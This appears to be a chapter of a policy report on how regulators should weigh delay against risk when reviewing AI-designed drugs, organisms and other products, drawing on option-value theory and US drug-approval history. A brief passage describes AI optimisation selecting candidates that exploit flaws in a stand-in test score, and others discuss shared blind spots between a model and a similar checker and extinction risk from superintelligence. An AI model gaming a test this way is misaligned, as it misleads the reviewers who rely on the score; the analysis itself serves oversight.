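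### When nobody can undo a release

So far we have assumed that a bad release lasts ten years. Regulators can often end one much sooner, but some can't be ended at all. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the standard way to treat irreversible decisions. Its example was wild land that a developer could build on now or later but could never restore. Waiting keeps both choices open while people learn what the land is worth. The benefit of waiting is called "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

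Suppose an AI system designs a mosquito that cannot carry malaria and that spreads by breeding with wild ones. There is a 90% chance that the mosquito prevents 1,000 deaths a year and a 10% chance that it causes 5,000 a year in some unforeseen way. A two-year study in a sealed facility would determine which is true.

| Policy | Expected net lives saved over ten years |
|---|---|
| Release now, with no way back | 4,000 |
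| Study for two years, then release only if safe | 7,200 |
| Release now, and remove after two years if harmful | 8,000 |

Given the same odds and benefits, the reviewer should release a discovery at once if it can be removed later and wait if it can't. A drug is closer to the first case because a regulator can stop its sale, although the regulator cannot undo the harm to people who have already taken it. A breeding organism is closer to the second, as are published instructions for making a virus more dangerous, since readers keep their copies.

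Dixit and Pindyck reached a similar result in 1994 for a firm deciding whether to build a factory before it knows the price of its product. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argues that their option value is equivalent to Arrow and Fisher's, but the two differ in the mosquito example. Dixit and Pindyck's is the gain from being allowed to postpone, which is 7,200 minus 4,000, or 3,200 lives. Arrow and Fisher's is the gain from learning during the wait. Without learning, a two-year wait would leave eight years at 400 lives a year, or 3,200, so learning adds 4,000. The two measures differ by the 800 lives lost to the delay, which Arrow and Fisher's leaves out.

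Anyone who cites their figure as a reason to wait must therefore still subtract the loss from delay. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) make much the same point in *Quasi-Option Value*, where the option value is never negative but the net benefit of waiting can be. If the mosquito had a 99% chance of being safe, immediate release would save 9,400 lives on average and waiting would save 7,920, even if the release were irreversible.

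Deaths during the wait are also irreversible, and the calculation counts all of them. But the reviewer can still release the mosquito next year despite those deaths, whereas an irreversible release rules out changing course.

### Limited release

A reviewer can also release a product to a few people and watch what happens, as in a clinical trial. This is most useful when only use can show whether the product works. Suppose the lung drug has a 6% chance of working and two years of use would show whether it does. Refusing it would save nobody. Releasing it to everyone would lose a net 256 lives in those two years and save an expected 480 over the next eight, for a gain of 224. Giving it to only 5% of patients at first would lose about 13 lives and save the same 480 later.

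Fisher and Hanemann accept that irreversible projects can have the same feature. If people can learn about a project only by starting it, the case for doing some of it becomes stronger. How much stronger depends on how quickly the information arrives. Their example is oil companies, which can drill a few exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth developing.

Limited release is sometimes a worse choice than full release. If the lung drug has a 25% chance of working, releasing it to everyone and withdrawing it after two years if it fails would save 2,200 lives on average. Releasing it to a tenth of patients first would save 2,020, and a two-year trial without wider release would save 2,000. If reviewers learn as much from wide use as from narrow use, and withdrawal is easy, a product already expected to do more good than harm should go to everyone.

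Often those conditions don't hold. Claxton et al. (2012), in work for the UK health secretary, distinguish approving a treatment while research continues from allowing it only in research. They argue that "only in research" can be right even for a treatment that looks worthwhile, if there are large costs that nobody could recover or if approval would make the research impossible. Patients have little reason to accept a placebo once they can get the drug from their own doctor. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* adds that it is hard to change clinical guidelines back and move patients to another treatment. It also notes that under restriction, patients outside the study get the worse treatment while it runs.

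A company can exploit staged release by stopping its trial when the results look best. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, design a contract that removes this advantage. The contract uses an evidence score. For a useless drug, the score has at most a 1-in-10 chance of ever reaching 10 and at most a 1-in-100 chance of ever reaching 100. Suppose the trial costs $50 million. The regulator could allow sales worth $250 million when the score reaches 10 and another $2.5 billion when it reaches 100. A useless drug would then earn at most $25 million on average from each stage, or $50 million in total, so its maker could not expect a profit no matter when it stopped the trial.

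This would be hard to apply to drugs because the FDA does not cap profits. A regulator might approximate it by limiting the number of patients at each stage. The contract also protects only against companies that know their drug is useless. It does not account for side effects, which a regulator would have to weigh separately.

Limited release fails when the thing released can spread further, as when an organism released in one valley moves to another. It also fails when harm is rare or late. If a drug kills 1 in 10,000 users, a release to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of causing no deaths, and a later release to a million people would kill about 100. Two years of monitoring would miss a cancer that takes ten years to appear.

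Sometimes the test itself causes harm. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons, but it was 15 (Nielsen, 2026, *Which Future?*). The fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

### When a second test pays

If 20 of 1,000 candidate products work, a test with 90% power and a 2.5% false-positive rate passes 18 of them, along with about 24 of the 980 that don't work. More than half of the products that pass are useless. A second, independent test of the same quality would leave about 16 products that work and, on average, fewer than one that doesn't.

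Suppose the second test takes two years and each working product saves 500 life-years a year. Delaying 18 working products by two years loses 18,000 life-years. The second test also wrongly rejects 1.8 of them on average. If each of those stays unavailable for a further ten years, another 9,000 life-years are lost, for a total of 27,000. The test prevents about 24 false approvals, so it saves life-years overall only if each of them would have caused the loss of more than about 1,130 life-years.

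A product taken by 10,000 people would do that much harm if it shortened each life by about six weeks. A toxic drug could easily do that. A useless but harmless pill would not, unless patients took it instead of something that works.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Life-years each false approval must cost for the second test to pay |
|---|---|
| None | 1,130 |
| The second test takes six months | 570 |
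| Both tests run at once, so the second adds no delay | 380 |
| 10% of candidates work, instead of 2% | 6,150 |
| 0.2% of candidates work | 110 |
| Each working product saves 5,000 life-years a year | 11,300 |
| The first test passes 10% of useless candidates | 280 |
| Half of the useless products that pass would fool any similar test | 2,260 |

The share of candidates that work matters most among these. When it rises from 0.2% to 10%, a false approval has to be more than fifty times as harmful as before to justify the second test. People who value lives equally may therefore disagree about whether to test twice because they disagree about how many candidates work. This is relevant to the FDA's move from requiring two trials by default to requiring one, although two drug trials can often run at the same time, which removes most of the delay.

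If withdrawal is easy, the regulator can do better than choosing between one test and two by allowing sales after the first test and withdrawing any product that fails the second. This avoids the 18,000 life-years lost to delay but leaves about 24 useless products on sale for two years. It is better than waiting as long as each useless product causes the loss of fewer than about 370 life-years a year. Accelerated approval follows a similar logic.

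### More candidates than tests

The second test in this example delays only the products that take it. When laboratories or trial sites are full, every test also delays the candidates behind it. Google DeepMind notes that many researchers already struggle to get time in experimental facilities. When candidates have to queue, the health lost to delay depends partly on the order in which they are tested.

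If only one candidate can be tested at a time, testing them in order of a simple score, highest first, minimises the loss. A candidate's score is the chance that it works and passes, multiplied by the life-years it would save each year and divided by the length of its test. Scheduling theorists call this the weighted shortest processing time rule. It works because swapping two neighbours in the queue changes only how long those two wait. Whichever goes second waits for the length of the other's test, so the total loss is smallest when the one with the higher score goes first.

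Here are three invented candidates, with tests that never make mistakes:

| Candidate | Chance that it works | Life-years saved per year if it works | Length of test | Expected life-years per year of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 1,000 | 3 years | 100 |
| B | 5% | 4,000 | 1 year | 200 |
| C | 60% | 200 | 6 months | 240 |

Testing them in the order C, B, A loses 1,710 expected life-years to waiting. Starting with the largest expected benefit gives the order A, B, C and loses 2,240. Starting with the one most likely to work gives C, A, B and loses 2,010. The best order saves up to 530 expected life-years without extra testing or a lower standard of proof.

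Limited capacity can also change which test to use. In Hagiwara and colleagues' example, the rough test returned about $5.8 million per dollar spent on testing, compared with about $4,600 for the accurate one. The rough test had the higher return per dollar even in cases where the accurate test was worth more for a single chemical. In those cases, a regulator with only one chemical to assess should use the accurate test, but one with thousands of untested chemicals and a fixed budget may prevent more harm by using the rough test on all of them.

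Under the ranking rule, a candidate that needs a long test may wait forever if quick tests keep arriving, so a regulator might reserve some slots for long trials. Similar candidates also shouldn't each get full credit, because once one drug for a disease succeeds, the next is worth only what it adds, and an AI system can easily propose fifty variants of the same molecule. The rule also puts treatments for rare diseases at the back of the queue unless someone gives them extra weight.

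The estimated chance of success is the least reliable input, because anyone who wants a slot has a reason to exaggerate it. A system's measured success rate on earlier candidates is harder to inflate than its own ranking of new ones.

### Candidates built to pass the test

The share of passing candidates that are useless depends on the test's size and power and on who chooses to take it. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* gives the example of a $10 million trial with a size of 5% and a power of 80%. If approval is worth $100 million, companies with useless drugs don't run the trial, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, they do run it, and with 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs are useless.

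*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) concludes that, to keep out companies that know their product is bad, the size of the test should equal the cost of the trial divided by the company's gain from approval. For an average phase III trial, this comes to about 15%, much more lenient than the usual 2.5%. But the most profitable drugs would need a stricter test. A $50 million trial for a drug worth $10 billion would need a size of 0.5%.

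Tetenov's rule is less reassuring for cheap tests. If a $1,000 laboratory test can win a start-up $1 million of investment, the rule requires a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and few laboratory tests are that strict. The rule is also meant to deter only companies that know their product is bad, so a company that mistakenly believes in its AI-designed drug will still submit it.

A useless candidate with a 2.5% chance of passing a test has a 40% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts. The usual correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of attempts. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, argue that the need for a correction depends on costs. If the cost of the research rises in proportion to the number of hypotheses, no correction is necessary, because the expense already discourages fishing for results. If extra hypotheses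 are free, the full correction is right. An AI system that runs thousands of analyses on one dataset is close to the free case, while a company that pays for a separate human trial of each drug is close to the proportional one.

An AI system can also optimise its candidates for the test. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, generates many solutions to a problem, keeps the highest-scoring ones and uses them to produce the next generation. This works well when the score measures exactly what people want, but if the score is only a stand-in, the process also selects for candidates that exploit the score's faults. Google DeepMind therefore treats AlphaEvolve's best materials as leads that somebody still has to make and measure.

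This effect can make a test almost worthless. The cheap laboratory test described earlier raised the share of working candidates from 1% to about 8% because it passed only 10% of the useless ones. If optimisation makes it pass 60% of them, only 1.5% of the candidates that pass will work. The best protection is a final test that was not used to design the candidates. Human trials have this advantage because they are too slow and expensive for anyone to run thousands of them during design.

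Errors that many outputs share are a separate problem. If the errors in the 980 useless candidates are independent, the test with a size of 2.5% will usually pass between 15 and 34 of them. But if one AI model designed them all with the same flaw, and there is a 2.5% chance that the test cannot detect it, the test will pass either none of them or all 980. The average is still about 24 false approvals, but a health system that could cope with 24 bad products might not cope with 980.

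If all the approved products share a flaw that the original tests missed but a different method can detect, using that method on even a handful will expose it, and the regulator can then stop the whole batch. Repeating the original tests on every product would not help, nor would asking a similar AI model to check the results if it had the same blind spot.

### Small chances of very large harm

Most drugs can harm only the people who take them, but organisms that spread and instructions for making weapons can harm people who never agreed to the risk, possibly in very large numbers. Two well-known analyses compare deaths from waiting with a small or larger chance of catastrophe. Both are about whether and when to build very powerful AI, not about reviewing what an AI system produces.

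Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines that society can adopt an AI technology which immediately kills everyone with some probability and otherwise makes people richer. Adoption is worthwhile if the risk is below

1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI)

Jones assumes that AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. With a standard degree of risk aversion, the highest acceptable risk is then 4.9%, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7.1%. If AI also halved the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the highest acceptable risk would be 29%. Longer lives raise it more because they are "in the same units" as the lives at risk, whereas Jones assumes that extra consumption matters less as people get richer.

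*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful superintelligence extended that to 1,400 years, launching it would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it would kill everyone was below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

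Those limits compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that waiting can make AI safer, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. Very fast and very slow progress on safety both favour an early launch, because very fast progress soon removes most of the risk and very slow progress makes waiting nearly useless. Giving less weight to distant years makes the best delay longer.

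The calculation counts only people alive now. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objects that the model assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. A respondent concedes that counting only existing people is not the right view all things considered, but defends working out what it implies.

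The reasoning about waiting also applies to AI outputs. Suppose an AI system designs a vaccine that spreads from person to person and would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of turning into a disease that kills 100 million people. That risk amounts to 100,000 expected deaths. If a year of testing would halve it, testing would prevent 50,000 expected deaths, while 10,000 people would die during the delay, so the reviewer should wait. If the risk were 1 in 20,000, the same year would prevent only 2,500 expected deaths, and the reviewer should release the vaccine. But there may be no way to tell these two risks apart, and an ordinary trial certainly can't do it.

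The high limits on acceptable risk don't apply to a single drug, because they depend on benefits that no single drug could match, such as halving everyone's death rate. A product that saves 1,000 lives a year for 50 years saves 50,000. With about 8 billion people now alive, that would justify at most a 6 in a million chance of human extinction, and less if future generations count.

The surgery analogy also does not fit, because a surgical patient takes the risk and gets the benefit, while most of the people endangered by a spreading organism may not have the disease it is meant to prevent. Jones acknowledges treating a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. For products that could spread, changing the product may be more useful than continuing to estimate the risk. A vaccine that cannot pass from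 person to person would protect fewer people, but a regulator could stop its use.

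## Before-and-after studies of stricter and faster drug review

Changes in US drug law offer a way to measure how many useless products a stricter rule keeps out and how many good ones it delays or prevents, which the models leave open. Congress made review much stricter in 1962, when it required companies to prove that a drug works and ended the rule that let a drug go on sale if the FDA failed to act in time. In 1992 it sped up review substantially by having companies pay fees for extra reviewers in return for faster decisions. Few people dispute that new drugs became scarcer after the first change and that reviews got shorter after the second. They disagree about how much of this the laws caused, and how many deaths the laws prevented or caused.

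### Peltzman's estimate of the 1962 law

Companies introduced 233 new chemical entities in the US between 1957 and 1961, and 76 between 1967 and 1971. A new chemical entity is a drug whose active ingredient had not been sold there before. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas report in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that new drugs' share of total sales fell just as steeply, from 20% to 5.5%. So at least some of the missing drugs would have sold.

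In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without the 1962 law. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he fitted an equation that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the market, measured by figures such as prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors. He then put in the figures for later years. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, reports the result as about 41 new drugs a year without the law, against 16 with it. Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the law.

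Having fewer new drugs is a loss only if the missing ones would have been useful. Supporters of the law believed that companies had been persuading doctors to buy useless drugs. Peltzman reasoned that, if so, demand for a typical new drug should have fallen as doctors learned it was useless. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Peltzman compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference. He concluded that the law saved patients only about $100 million a year in wasted spending. He estimated that it cost them $300 million to $400 million a year through having fewer drugs and less information about them, and about $50 million through higher prices, because costly approval kept competitors out. He put the net loss at $250 million to $350 million a year, which he compared to a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases.

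Peltzman was more tentative about safety. He weighed occasional disasters like thalidomide against delays to major advances, and cautiously concluded that the law had so far neither made drugs much safer nor blocked an extraordinary treatment. He still believed Americans would be better off accepting more risk of such disasters in return for faster progress.

The main estimate's weakest point is that it treats sales as a measure of a drug's value. Seidman notes that the doctor who chooses a drug doesn't pay for it, and seldom learns much from experience without a controlled trial. Sales would also have held up if doctors had never discovered that the drugs were useless. Peltzman did check his conclusion against expert ratings from hospitals, state welfare agencies and the American Medical Association. According to Grabowski and colleagues, the ratings suggested that fewer than 10% of new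 drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962.

### Objections, and a comparison with Britain

Senator Gaylord Nelson held five days of hearings on the subject in early 1973. The FDA argued that the decline in new drugs had begun before the 1962 law. Peltzman's equation already allowed for changes in demand, however, and he had found that the relationship between demand and new drugs shifted after 1962. The agency also said the number of important new drugs had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman later replied that its criteria for importance were highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of the same FDA list did show a statistically significant change.

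Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman answered that he was not a pharmacologist, and that his estimate depended as much on drugs that companies had never developed, which nobody could name. This was a fair answer, but it meant that no doctor could check the estimate by looking at patients.

The FDA maintained that Americans lacked no valuable drug that was "known to be safe and effective". Seidman calls this close to a tautology, since a drug counted as known to be safe and effective only if it had the evidence the FDA required for approval. In 1974 Richard Crout, who ran the agency's drug bureau, retracted the claim. He told a Senate hearing that some foreign drugs did offer gains in effectiveness, safety or convenience, and that any lag in important drugs was an inevitable result of the legal standards, which he still opposed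 repealing.

Other economists raised a more serious objection. Peltzman attributed to the law every change after 1962 that his equation did not predict, but companies may also have been running out of easy discoveries. Thalidomide had made doctors and manufacturers more cautious, and they might have stayed so "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing", as the economist Stanley Lebergott put it. Better laboratory methods had also made safety testing more expensive, regardless of the law.

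Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a comparison to separate the effects of these causes from the effect of the law. British companies faced the same scientific problems, and thalidomide had been sold there, so fear should have had at least as much effect. But Britain did not require formal proof that a drug works until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per dollar of research, with 1966–70 set to 100.

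| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

By the late 1960s, the number of new drugs per research dollar had fallen about sixfold in the US and threefold in Britain, which suggests that the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. More careful calculations give a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. Based on those estimates, the US would have had about 29 to 37 new drugs a year without the law, instead of 16, if research spending had been the same. That is a large loss, though smaller than Peltzman's forecast of 41 a year implies.

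The comparison probably understates the US law's effect. Britain started its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies had to meet American rules to sell in America, both of which would have reduced British output. However, the British figures include only two years before 1962, so the baseline is uncertain. British output fell steeply after 1970, when Britain began to require proof of effectiveness, which fits the idea that this requirement reduces output.

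### What the Drug Efficacy Study found

The 1962 law also required the FDA to find out whether the thousands of drugs it had cleared on safety alone were effective. The agency asked the National Academy of Sciences for help in 1966. *The Drug Efficacy Study*, the academy's report, describes how 180 specialists in thirty panels reviewed the companies' evidence, the FDA's files and the medical literature. They judged each claim for each drug separately, making tens of thousands of decisions.

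Waxman (2003), in *A History of Adverse Drug Experiences*, reports that more than 80% of the uses for which companies had promoted the drugs under review lacked adequate evidence. By the end of the FDA's formal review, 1,099 of 3,443 drugs (32%) could not be shown to work for any use and had to leave the market. Some had been among the 200 best-selling drugs. Waxman was a congressman defending the law, but the counts come from the official review.

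A third is much more than the under 10% in Peltzman's expert ratings. The figures differ partly because Peltzman looked at new chemical entities, while the official review covered every kind of product, including many that combined two or more existing drugs. Time's *Clearing Out Old Medicines* says the FDA mostly faulted the big companies' products, especially combinations, as ineffective in the form offered rather than hazardous. The burden of proof also differed, because a drug failed the review if nobody could show that it worked. Some of the 1,099 may have worked but never had a proper trial.

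Both findings can be right. Before 1962, most new active ingredients probably did something useful, but a large share of the products on pharmacy shelves had no good evidence behind them. But best-selling drugs failed the review, which undermines Peltzman's assumption that a drug's sales reflect its value.

Patients can die if they take a harmless but ineffective drug in place of one that works. Waxman recounts that in the 1930s a company sold a product called Banbar for diabetes, and patients took it instead of insulin. The FDA traced many of these patients and found that a large number had died. It took the company to court and lost, because the law at the time required proof of deliberate fraud.

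The review corrected mistaken approvals slowly, which bears on the critics' argument that such approvals get corrected while mistaken rejections don't. Most of the proceedings ended long ago, but FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision on a group of combined hormone tablets in May 2026, almost 64 years after the law passed. A few other cases remain open, including one on a slow-release form of nitroglycerin, and those drugs may stay on sale in the meantime. Any calculation that assumes a regulator will withdraw a useless product within two years should allow for cases like these.

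By contrast, *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a reply to Peltzman, argues that when no one sets a standard for trials, cheap, poor trials outcompete expensive, good ones because buyers can't tell them apart. Waxman says much the same about the years before 1962, when manufacturers rarely ran adequate tests of whether their drugs worked. Sellers of AI-generated products would have just as little reason to pay for good trials if nobody demanded them.

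### Wardell's comparison and the beta-blockers

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, named the missing drugs, as Nelson had asked Peltzman to do. He listed the drugs introduced in Britain and the US between 1962 and 1971 and found that the US had fallen well behind. He then reviewed the medical evidence on most of the drugs and concluded that Americans should generally have had them. British doctors told him the drugs were important, while American doctors had mostly never heard of them. Side effects had done little harm in Britain by comparison, so Wardell thought the US had lost more than it gained from its caution.

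Wardell and Lasagna add in *Regulation and Drug Development* that the 1962 requirements would not have prevented a disaster like thalidomide even if they had been in force. Wardell wanted to keep review, but proposed a form of limited release in which doctors and hospitals equipped to monitor patients would get new drugs earlier.

The FDA took Wardell far more seriously than Peltzman, perhaps because he argued about particular drugs and the evidence on them. The agency had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. Staff members told Seidman that one official who could block approvals distrusted everything drug companies said and thought there were already enough drugs. Approvals resumed after managers reorganised the work, and by 1974 Wardell was telling senators that the agency had "improved markedly". Much of the delay had therefore come from how the FDA applied the law.

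Beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure, became the standard example. The US had one, propranolol, which the FDA approved in 1968, three years after Britain did. Britain also had practolol and oxprenolol, which some patients with asthma or heart failure could take when propranolol was too dangerous for them. Peltzman had mentioned those two drugs to Nelson's committee.

Practolol turned out to be a poor example of the harm done by slow drug review. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, lists about 1,000 injury claims from British patients between 1969 and 1975, around 100 of them severe. Doctors recognised the side effects only after 250,000 patient-years of use, and no ordinary trial would have been big enough to find them. Americans avoided these injuries because practolol's maker never applied to the FDA, so it is hard to credit the agency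 with a correct refusal. Even so, practolol shows that counting the drugs available only abroad does not measure the lives lost at home.

The much larger death toll concerns a later use of these drugs. In November 1981 the FDA approved another beta-blocker, timolol, for preventing second heart attacks. The agency estimated that this use could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. How many people died because of the delay depends mostly on when the clock starts:

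| Start of the delay | Length | Deaths, according to Gieringer |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the timolol trial, in 1981 | 7 months | 4,000 to 5,800 |
| First clinical evidence for beta-blockers, in 1974 | 7 years | 45,000 to 70,000 |

The *Wall Street Journal* went further in a November 1981 editorial headed "100,000 Killed", to which the FDA commissioner replied. The longer period includes the time researchers spent finding out whether the treatment worked. Some of those deaths are a loss from delay only if the 1974 evidence was already strong enough to act on, as Wardell thought it was. If it was not, an approval in 1974 would have been a lucky guess, and approving drugs on such evidence would have let through others that later failed.

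Gieringer also concedes in a footnote that propranolol was on sale throughout and that doctors were free to prescribe it to heart attack patients. Few did so without FDA approval for that use. Their reluctance suggests that many would also have hesitated after an early approval, but the calculation assumes that every patient who could benefit would have received the drug from the first day. Even the lower range is therefore probably too high for the months it covers.

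### Gieringer's balance of lives

Gieringer tried to estimate in deaths what Peltzman had estimated in dollars. He started from the fall in US death rates between 1950 and 1977 for diseases where new drugs had helped, especially high blood pressure and stroke. After talking to medical experts, he credited the drugs with preventing 50 to 102 deaths a year per 100,000 people. In a population of 200 million, that is 100,000 to 204,000 fewer deaths a year by the end of the period.

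If every one of those drugs had arrived a year later, each step in the decline would also have come a year later, and the total loss would be the same 100,000 to 204,000 lives. Spread over 27 years, that is 37,000 to 76,000 lives a decade. Leaving out tuberculosis, whose main drugs date from before 1950, lowers the range to 32,000 to 65,000. Gieringer then adjusted for the FDA's approval times for important drugs, which various reports put at 8 to 19 months, and arrived at 21,000 to 120,000 lives a decade.

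To estimate the benefits of regulation, he listed drug accidents worldwide since 1950 that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. Three disasters dominate the list: thalidomide, an asthma inhaler that killed about 3,500 children in Britain and elsewhere, and a diarrhoea drug that injured about 11,000 people in Japan. If the US had suffered accidents at the rate of other developed countries, it would have had about 5,000 more casualties a decade, or 10,000 in the worst case, most of them injuries. By these figures, delay killed at least twice as many people as strict regulation spared from death or serious injury, and perhaps more than twenty times as many.

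Gieringer measures the harm of delay against having no review at all, but the benefit of review against the weaker review of other countries. This inconsistency makes little difference to the estimate. US government auditors had found that four of five foreign countries approved drugs 6 to 18 months sooner, and using that gap instead of the full approval time gives 16,000 to 114,000 lives lost to delay per decade, almost the same range.

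Other problems are harder to fix. Drugs for high blood pressure account for much of the benefit, but doctors underused them for more than a decade after the first ones appeared, until a public campaign in the early 1970s, so approving them a year earlier would not have brought the whole benefit forward by a year. Most of the drugs behind the falling death rates also predate 1962, so the estimate applies modern delays to drugs that mostly weren't delayed. The list of accidents also leaves out people who died because they took a useless drug instead of an effective one, which the Drug Efficacy Study suggests was a common danger. Gieringer also points to omissions that understate the harm from regulation, such as nonfatal but disabling strokes and drugs that companies never brought to market.

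The evidence supports his more modest conclusion, that delays to important drugs can cause tens of thousands of deaths a decade, but it gives little support to any particular ratio between the two losses. Major disasters have happened about once every two or three decades, so a single worse one would change the balance. The record also covers only ordinary drugs, so it provides almost no evidence about products that could spread from person to person.

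Gieringer wanted to let patients buy unapproved drugs that carried a clear warning. He argued that warnings would have prevented most of the accidents on his list about as well as a ban. That may be true of side effects, since a pregnant woman can avoid a drug that nobody has tested in pregnancy. Warnings help less with drugs that do nothing, because a doctor can't learn whether a drug works from a label that calls it unproven. Waxman's history suggests that companies would not have paid to find out.

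### Generic drugs

Peltzman's critics could argue that the drugs the law kept out might have been worthless. Mulligan avoids this objection by studying generics, which are copies of drugs that have lost patent protection. Doctors have used the originals for years, so keeping a copy off the market protects hardly anyone from an ineffective drug. The delay still causes losses, mostly through higher prices.

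In 2012 Congress introduced user fees for generic drugs to pay for more reviewers, but over the next three years the median approval time rose from 32 months to 42. By 2015 the FDA had thousands of generic drug applications waiting. Review improved only after 2017, when Congress renewed the fees and told the FDA to put drugs with few competitors first, and a new commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, made competition a priority. Monthly approvals rose from 54 to 73 during Gottlieb's two years, then fell to 61.

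The order of approvals matters because prices depend on the number of competitors. According to FDA figures, a single generic sold for only 6% less than the brand. The discount was 48% with two generics and 56% with three. In Mulligan's model, the first generic makes society slightly worse off, because its maker spends money to get approved and the original company has less reason to invent the next drug. The second and third generics bring the largest gains.

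Mulligan estimates the total gain from easier entry between 2012 and 2020 at about 1% of what the drugs earned before their patents expired. Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law did harm equal to about 8% of drug revenue. Mulligan's estimate supports the claim that barriers to entry cost patients money, but it can't confirm Peltzman's larger estimate, which depended on the value of drugs that never existed. Mulligan also assumes that lower entry costs caused the whole increase in the number of generics, and does not convert the gain into lives.

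### The 1992 user-fee law

The 1962 law raised both the standard of proof and the waiting time, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 is a cleaner test of delay because the evidence required for approval officially stayed the same. Under the act, companies pay the FDA a fee with each application, and the agency hires more reviewers and commits to deadlines.

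*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that the faster access was worth $11 billion to $13 billion to companies and $5 billion to $19 billion to consumers, depending on how much power companies had to set prices. It converted the total gain of $18 billion to $31 billion into 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, which implies a rate of $100,000 per life-year. The life-years were therefore calculated from the economic gain, not from data on how long patients lived.

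To estimate the harm, Philipson and colleagues looked at drugs submitted during the law's first two periods and later withdrawn for safety reasons. They calculated an "extreme upper bound" of about 56,000 life-years lost. By these estimates, the law did at least three times as much good as harm. The version published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2008 lowered the bottom of the range to 140,000 life-years but left the top and the estimate of harm unchanged.

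The gap between benefit and harm narrows when the companies' profits are left out. At the same $100,000 per life-year, the 2005 estimate of the consumers' gain alone is worth 50,000 to 190,000 life-years, and the lower figure is slightly below the upper bound on harm. Profits pay for research that may save lives later, but they are not lives saved by getting today's drugs sooner. The estimate of harm includes some losses the law did not cause, because a slower review would have missed many of the same dangers. It also leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

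*Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval Has Also Seen Increased Black-Box Warnings and Market Withdrawals* (Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2014) examined whether faster reviews had let more dangerous drugs through. It followed 748 drugs approved between 1975 and 2009, for up to 16 years each. Of every 100 drugs approved before the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, 21.2 were withdrawn or received a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug label, compared with 26.7 of every 100 approved afterwards. The increase could mean that hurried reviewers missed more, but it could equally mean that the FDA had become quicker to issue warnings or that companies were developing riskier drugs.

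The economist Mary Olson compared individual drugs in *The Risk We Bear* (2008) and found more reports of serious adverse reactions for drugs that were reviewed faster. But the FDA deliberately speeds up review of drugs for serious diseases. Suppose it reviews cancer drugs in six months and allergy pills in twelve, and 20% of the cancer drugs and 5% of the allergy pills later turn out to have a serious hazard. The fast group would look four times as dangerous even if another six months of review would have caught nothing. Olson adjusted for differences between the drugs, but she could adjust only for those she measured.

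*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The deadline group had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, but because there were so few withdrawals, the plausible range ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal.

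This design is better than comparing quickly reviewed drugs with slowly reviewed ones, because a deadline puts pressure on reviewers of every kind of drug. But reviewers may approve the easy cases early and argue over the doubtful ones until time runs out, so the drugs approved just before a deadline may have been riskier anyway. If the finding is right, it is a stronger argument against rigid deadlines than against hiring extra reviewers.

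Some studies found no significant difference in safety. Berndt and colleagues, the same team as Philipson's, reported in *Industry Funding of the FDA* (2005) that the share of drugs withdrawn for safety had not changed significantly. Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, found no significant link between review times and serious adverse events. Such studies can miss a real increase in risk because withdrawals are rare. Suppose companies withdraw 3% of new drugs, or 9 out of 300. If faster review raised the risk by half, they would withdraw 13 or 14 of the next 300, and a difference that large often arises by chance.

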